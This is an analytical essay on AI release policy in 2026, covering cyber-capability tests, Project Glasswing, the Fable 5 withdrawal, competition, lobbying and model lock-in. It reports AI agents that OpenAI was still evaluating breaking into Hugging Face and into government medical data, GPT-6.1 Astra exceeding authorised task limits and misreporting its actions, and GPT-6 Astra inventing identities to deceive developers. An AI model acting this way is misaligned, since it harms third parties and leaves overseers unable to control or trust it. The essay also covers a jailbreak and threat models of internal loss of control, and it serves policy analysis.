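| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, for about 50 selected partners |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request |
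| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | Date set for the general release of GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes an attack on HAWK, a proposed security standard |
| 4 November | The Chinese lab Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro free to download |
| 24 November | Britain reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| 1 December | Two OpenAI models beat the British government's hardest hacking test |

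### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack without help. One simulation has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

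That network was small and weakly defended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The April result was therefore a warning to organisations with neglected systems, but weaker evidence of the risk to well-run ones.

AISI then spent five months building a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

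Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 78%. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, used no active defenders, and accidentally gave the models some extra access at the start, so an ordinary customer would get less help than these results suggest. But AISI needed five months to make a test that lasted one generation of models, so even an institution that specialises in measuring AI is struggling to keep up.

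Forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the newer rate, capabilities would more than triple in eight months instead of doubling. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

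### What the defenders did with their time

Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It therefore gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme also called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

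The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with a weaker model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May the serious flaws in those projects had reached these stages:

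| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They agreed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported without checking because maintainers asked it to. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known fix, partly because it was still early and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes that nobody announced. But serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

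Suppose a team used to find ten flaws a month and fix all of them. A new model lets the team find 100 a month, but the team can still fix only ten. After six months it has a backlog of 540 known flaws, and an attacker with a similar model could find many of them too. More time helps this team only if it gets better at fixing flaws. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since it planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

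One comparison suggests that the ability to make repairs mattered at least as much as access to the strongest model. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says patching went faster largely because the companies were fixing their own code. The comparison is rough because those flaws were not necessarily serious, but it suggests that institutions can do a lot of useful defensive work with publicly available models.

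Many defenders had no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The second group covered these industries better, but it joined two months later and had to meet security requirements before starting. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the first 200 partners were 0.1% of it.

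That percentage understates the protection, because one repair to widely used software can protect millions of people. Anthropic chose partners partly for this reason and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital that takes a year to install an update gets little benefit from a repair its supplier made in May.

### A signature scheme withdrawn in a day

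Defenders responded much faster to a flaw in HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

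Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

The full learning loop took about a day after publication, but this was an unusually easy case. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers didn't have to replace software or persuade customers to switch. They had the authority to withdraw it themselves, and other experts could check the mathematics without waiting for an attack. The review process also existed to find such flaws before people depended on a scheme. If banks had already been using HAWK, they might have needed years to replace it, even though its designers could still have disowned it in a day.

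Anthropic found the flaw with a model that the public could not use. HAWK is therefore evidence that institutions can learn from a developer's private research if the developer publishes its findings. It does not support the idea that institutions need a general release to learn.

### The attacks that followed

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had for months seen many more software fixes but no matching rise in attacks. That was still the official view on 3 November, when the agency's head, Richard Horne, said that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes Horne's warning that attacks were likely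 to increase.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may refer to slightly different things, since an attacker can use AI without exploiting a newly discovered flaw. Even so, the increase had probably been under way for about two months before the agency told the public. That is a long delay at the second link of the loop, given that a model can become obsolete in three months.

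The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that they combined automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. In minutes, they could find a forgotten key or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

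Project Glasswing therefore mainly addressed a different problem. Its partners looked for unknown flaws in shared software, but many victims had left known weaknesses in their own systems, which no supplier could fix for them. The lack of attacks using new flaws might mean that Glasswing closed those flaws in time, or that attackers did not need them. Anthropic left no similar set of software unscanned for comparison, so nobody can say how many attacks the programme prevented.

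The British government responded by expanding a four-week trial of AI on its own networks into a larger programme, which found hundreds of possible problems. It planned a £70 million centre to look for weaknesses across the economy and put £60 million into the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. It also planned to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. This was fast for a government, but the centre was still only a plan in November, when attacks were already rising.

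### How long the head start lasted

AISI describes the gap between the best hosted models and the best open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier hosted models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as a model released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

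If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict this from its results, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. AISI also had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so the networks gave weaker evidence.

Moonshot published the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro almost seven months after the first Glasswing partners got access. By then, the second group had had access for at most five months. Ordinary customers had been able to use Fable 5 for four months, though its filters blocked some legitimate security work. The organisations that joined last often had the most work to do.

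The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This reduced its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The removal helps somewhat, but anyone with the model's files can train it further. One test score is also not enough to judge whether the model is as capable as Mythos Preview. The rise in British attacks began before these files were public, so other models must have contributed to it at first.

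Hosted rivals caught up even sooner. AISI attributed the large jumps in April to two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could attack well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI was therefore selling the public a stronger model than the one Anthropic had withheld seven months earlier. Safeguards may have improved enough to justify this, or the standard for withholding a model may have slipped. AISI's December test doesn't show which, because AISI turned the safeguards off.

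### Eighteen days without Fable

Fable 5 was Anthropic's attempt to offer the public a model of the same class, with strong filters against hacking. Days after its launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

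The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models on these grounds would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every model. Steptoe, a law firm, adds that in one case the model showed how to exploit a flaw, so the government and Anthropic may have disagreed partly about how much that mattered.

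The government lifted the order after 18 days. Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. The government's AI lab also tested Anthropic's new filter. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the government's concerns. The episode showed that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, but other developers couldn't learn much from it about what would make their own models safe enough.

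OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed under milder restrictions. In June, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary early access for the government, for up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of customers, but said this should not become the normal process because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the general release was set for 9 July, less than two weeks later. That is enough time to test a filter, but not enough for most organisations to improve their defences.

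### Does holding models back leave society less prepared?

Anthropic's case for waiting is that a model like Mythos Preview would make it much cheaper for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. In June, the company expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. On this view, a delay gives defenders a limited time to prepare, and they should use all of it.

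A member of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, disagrees in *Beware delaying public deployment*. The essay is about the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those it offers to the public. It recommends that developers not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and their own use of the model.

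The argument starts with how a company might lose control of AI. Staff use a new model to help build a stronger one, which helps build the next. If one of these models has goals its developers did not intend, it could pass those goals on to its successors long before the public sees any of the models. Checking only models that are about to go on sale would then be too late. A similar danger arises if a small group inside the company uses the models to seize power.

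Holding back the public version does not slow this process, and it leaves outsiders with an outdated idea of what AI can do. Suppose a company's models improve by 2 points a month on some scale, and the public gets each model one month after the company does. The gap is 2 points. If the company delays releases by another three months, the gap becomes 8 points, and if AI then doubles the speed of research, it becomes 16. If development instead ran at half its original speed, the gap would be 4 points, even with the longer delay. When a long delay ends, the public also gets a larger jump in capability, which defeats one purpose of releasing models gradually.

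An obvious objection to public release is that it helps criminals and terrorists as well as researchers. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It argues that the effect over one to five years is unclear, because wider access also lets more defenders prepare. In the longer run, it argues, delay is probably harmful, since the greatest dangers may then come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents. The essay also argues that defence against biological weapons is probably harder than defence against hacking, but that refusing dangerous biology questions hinders defenders less than refusing hacking questions does.

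Another objection is that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or copy its abilities, which would leave everyone less time to adapt. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but its guess is that the benefits outweigh it. The essay is tentative throughout, and acknowledges that delaying a release might lead to wider agreement to slow development.

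Events in 2026 support part of each side's case. Institutions learned from a model they couldn't buy. AISI tested Mythos Preview, and by June the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand was warning that AI would transform cyber operations within months. The essay's claim that limited access misses most of the benefits of a public release may therefore be too pessimistic. But this learning depended on Anthropic announcing the model and letting outsiders test it. Anthropic had already been using a version for six weeks when it announced the model, and a company that kept quiet would have given nobody a reason to prepare.

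For hacking, which testers can measure in advance, a short delay with published test results seems better than an immediate release. The case for delay is much weaker for social harms such as emotional dependence. The essay is also right that delaying release does not protect against what a model does inside the company. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No public release could have revealed this harm.

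### Anthropic's waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, the day OpenAI proposed capability thresholds, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced some delays of the kind the essay had asked for. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei admitted that the 14-day wait was much shorter than the 60 days he had called for.

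Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The 14-day wait slows internal use a little, but the pause in releases has no fixed end. If the pause lasts longer than two weeks, the gap between the models Anthropic uses internally and those available to the public could still grow.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and the delay doesn't bind its rivals. The estimate comes from a model, not a measurement, and it leaves out much of what Anthropic wanted from the delay, which was time to protect the AI model's files from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well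 its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

Lifland welcomed the announcement but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Either way, two or three extra days would do little for the maintainers in Project Glasswing, who needed two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw.

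## Competition, lobbying and dependence after AI releases

Anthropic's delay does not bind its rivals, and competition is a problem for iterative deployment in general. A release gives institutions experience of AI, but it may also push competitors to move faster, tempt companies to lower their standards, and leave customers dependent on products they then resist giving up. Releases would then give institutions less time to adapt than advocates expect.

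### The race after ChatGPT

Before November 2022, several companies had built chatbots but not released them to the public. Google announced one, LaMDA, in 2021. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it.

Google and Anthropic changed course within months of ChatGPT's launch. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022, and the company announced a public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. The same week, Microsoft, which had reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Anthropic released Claude in March, explaining that it did so because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

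OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a safety report published with the model in March 2023, described an "acceleration risk" that releases would encourage developers to race, weaken safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. Forecasters whom OpenAI consulted predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce this risk, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra delay.

Investment also rose, though not immediately. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and about the same in 2023, partly because Amazon was building fewer warehouses. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026, as reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), add up to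 as much as $740 billion, almost five times the 2022 figure. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

Defenders of OpenAI can reply that the race would have happened anyway. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and several labs had built capable models with it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so investors did not need a popular chatbot to see the potential.

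This is persuasive about whether a race would have started, but less so about when. Google and Anthropic had working models but were holding them back. If ChatGPT brought the race forward by even a year, institutions lost a year to adapt, which is most of the 15 months California took to replace its vetoed AI bill.

The evidence shows that ChatGPT's launch changed what rivals released and suggests that it also sped up development. Nobody can say by how much, because better models would have attracted money even if companies had shown them only to investors.

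### OpenAI's rule about its rivals

Competition could also weaken companies' safety standards. Anthropic warned of this when it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, saying that without the law, labs might have growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

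These conditions are stricter than a promise to match the competition, but they could still allow standards to slip. Suppose a criminal tries every available model, and each poorly protected one has an independent 50% chance of giving dangerous help. The first raises the criminal's chance of getting that help from zero to 50%, the second to 75%, and the third to about 88%. The second and third companies each add less risk than the one before and could call their own contribution modest, but together they add almost 38 percentage points.

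Under the framework, OpenAI also counts rivals' models as part of the "baseline risk" when it decides whether its ordinary safeguards are good enough. It promises a public announcement only in the clause on adjustments, so outsiders may not know how much a rival's behaviour influenced a particular release.

Under another provision, if OpenAI has found that a model falls below its "High" capability threshold, versions derived from it will ordinarily need no new safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This is sensible for one update, but small increases over ten updates could add up.

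Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause on rivals and of the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI defended the removal, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

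But OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026, and permission to loosen a safeguard is not evidence that it has loosened one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company declared its original 2023 framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September, Altman told Fortune that the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

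### Which harms are acceptable?

In October 2026 Politico asked Altman how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's. He answered that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He would accept "bounded risks" but not catastrophic ones, and the longer extract in Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) gives a serious loss of control as an example of a catastrophic risk.

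Accepting "bounded" harm is not necessarily a lower standard. OpenAI's 2023 case for gradual release already assumed that mistakes would happen, and societies accept some harm from cars and medicines. But it is unclear how much harm counts as "bounded". Altman would not restrict access to AI to eliminate some harms, including major hacks. Under OpenAI's framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people or $1 billion. A hack that cost $20 billion would be catastrophic under the law but not severe under OpenAI's framework. Unless Altman gives his own figure, nobody will be able to tell whether his tolerance for harm has grown.

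### The model OpenAI did not release

A week before the interview appeared, OpenAI had confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the limits of an authorised task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

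Scrapping Astra 6.1 was bad for OpenAI's business. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that the decision came the day before the company's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision is good evidence that a safety test can still stop a launch at a company under heavy competitive pressure.

It is weaker evidence that standards have held steady, because the comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. On the day the news broke, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, including by inventing identities to deceive developers. Without a fixed baseline, a company could reject its worst models and still let its standards slip.

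Jackson's main objection is that OpenAI made the decision alone. Its rivals may choose differently. OpenAI planned to build later models on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI's written rules weakened somewhat in 2025, but it does not show a steady decline. The tightening in 2026 is also weak evidence for learning by release, because it followed an accident with models that OpenAI was still testing.

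### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can also influence the rules that governments write. They have an advantage because they hold most of the evidence about how people use their models and what goes wrong. Jackson writes that when OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company seems not to have told officials for weeks.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions:

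- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- **Outside evaluators.** They would register with the department and check the labs' models. Labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
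- **State laws.** The bill would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights laws alone.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

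The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, which is the bill's most serious flaw for an institution that wants to learn. Since the bill would also override state laws, Congress would have to pass another law each time the rules proved too weak. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

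Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped for. He said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to give states a clearer role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. He defended the need for a court but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm.

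Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. That seems right for irreversible harms. But Anthropic had a fair reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost its best public model for 18 days under an order whose grounds it disputed.

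But the draft was narrower than what Anthropic had publicly requested. In June, the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October draft also required the danger to be imminent. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be clearly dangerous for months before anyone could show that an attack was near.

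### Is this capture?

Lobbying becomes capture only if the company's interests prevail over the public's, and Congress had not passed the draft or any other major law on frontier AI. Critics found the draft's weaknesses within days, but only because someone leaked it. The news outlet Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a Senate bill on advanced AI (cited in Newsquawk, 2026). That would be more worrying, but the report relies on unnamed sources and does not establish whether Anthropic wanted a weaker or a stronger bill.

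AI companies also disagree with one another, which makes it harder for any one of them to control the rules. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts safety bill that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour safety rules. A rival group that wants lighter regulation planned to spend $125 million that year, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

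Conversely, some of Anthropic's opponents accuse it of wanting strict rules to keep competitors out. The framework Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. It would exempt small start-ups, so the accusation is not very convincing for this proposal, though the rules could still deter a company from growing past the limits.

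The evidence suggests that companies strongly influence what legislators know and which drafts they read, but it does not show that companies control what becomes law. California, New York and Illinois all passed safety laws despite industry opposition to earlier bills.

### Outside assessors with company passes

Legislators would depend less on companies for information if independent experts could examine the companies from the inside. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

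A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

This is an improvement on outside testing, in which evaluators often see only a finished model for a short time. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and work for an agency that can order a bank to change. The AI assessors are there because the companies invited them, and they can publish a warning but not stop a release. Delays also matter more than they might in banking, because if OpenAI asked for a three-month delay, a report might come out after the company had replaced the model.

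METR works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but its blind spots could also affect what the public knows about two of the leading labs. A legislature could reduce these problems fairly cheaply by giving assessors a right of access, limiting how long companies may delay a report, and having someone other than the company choose the assessors.

### The return of GPT-4o

Even a well-informed institution may meet resistance when it withdraws an AI system that people have come to depend on. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had withdrawn in April. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed what had felt like a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake.

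OpenAI owned the model, ran it on its own computers and had a replacement ready, so this should have been one of the easiest withdrawals, but it failed because users wanted to keep the model. A regulator who ordered a similar withdrawal on safety grounds could expect the same protests, including from some of the people most at risk of depending on the chatbot.

The lock-in did not last, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after giving notice and reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Half a year of overlap with the newer models seems to have made the change much easier, though losing GPT-4o may still have hurt the users who remained.

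### American companies and Chinese models

Businesses can become dependent too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the practice a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and recommend keeping them out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

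Suppose a company uses one of these models in 100 internal tools, and an engineer needs four weeks per tool to replace the model and test the result. Four engineers would need almost two years. If the company had designed its tools so that each took only a week to change, they could finish in six months. These invented numbers illustrate how heavily the work of replacing a model depends on choices that companies make early.

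The chairs' estimate of "years" is a warning from politicians who want restrictions, not a measurement. Open-weight models also free companies from one kind of dependence, because no supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price. A company can switch whenever it likes, and would have difficulty mainly if a government ordered it to switch quickly.

The table compares these cases with GPT-6.1 Astra and the investment boom. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that five large companies' commitments include leases of up to 30 years.

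| What someone might want to undo | What it would take | Who would pay most | Evidence of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, before release | Cancelling a launch | OpenAI | Absent |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About six months' overlap with newer models | Attached users | Shown, but temporary |
| Chinese models in US companies | Rebuilding and retesting products | The companies using them | Suggested |
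| Data centres and leases | Finding other uses or breaking contracts | Shareholders and lenders | Suggested |

The investment may be the hardest to reverse. Companies that have promised to pay for data centres need customers to use them, which gives them a strong reason to oppose any rule that would slow AI's spread. Newfoundland's fish plants created similar pressure against cutting the cod quota, though they cost a tiny fraction as much. But data centres can run many kinds of software, including safer models, so the spending is a bigger obstacle to reducing AI use than to switching models.
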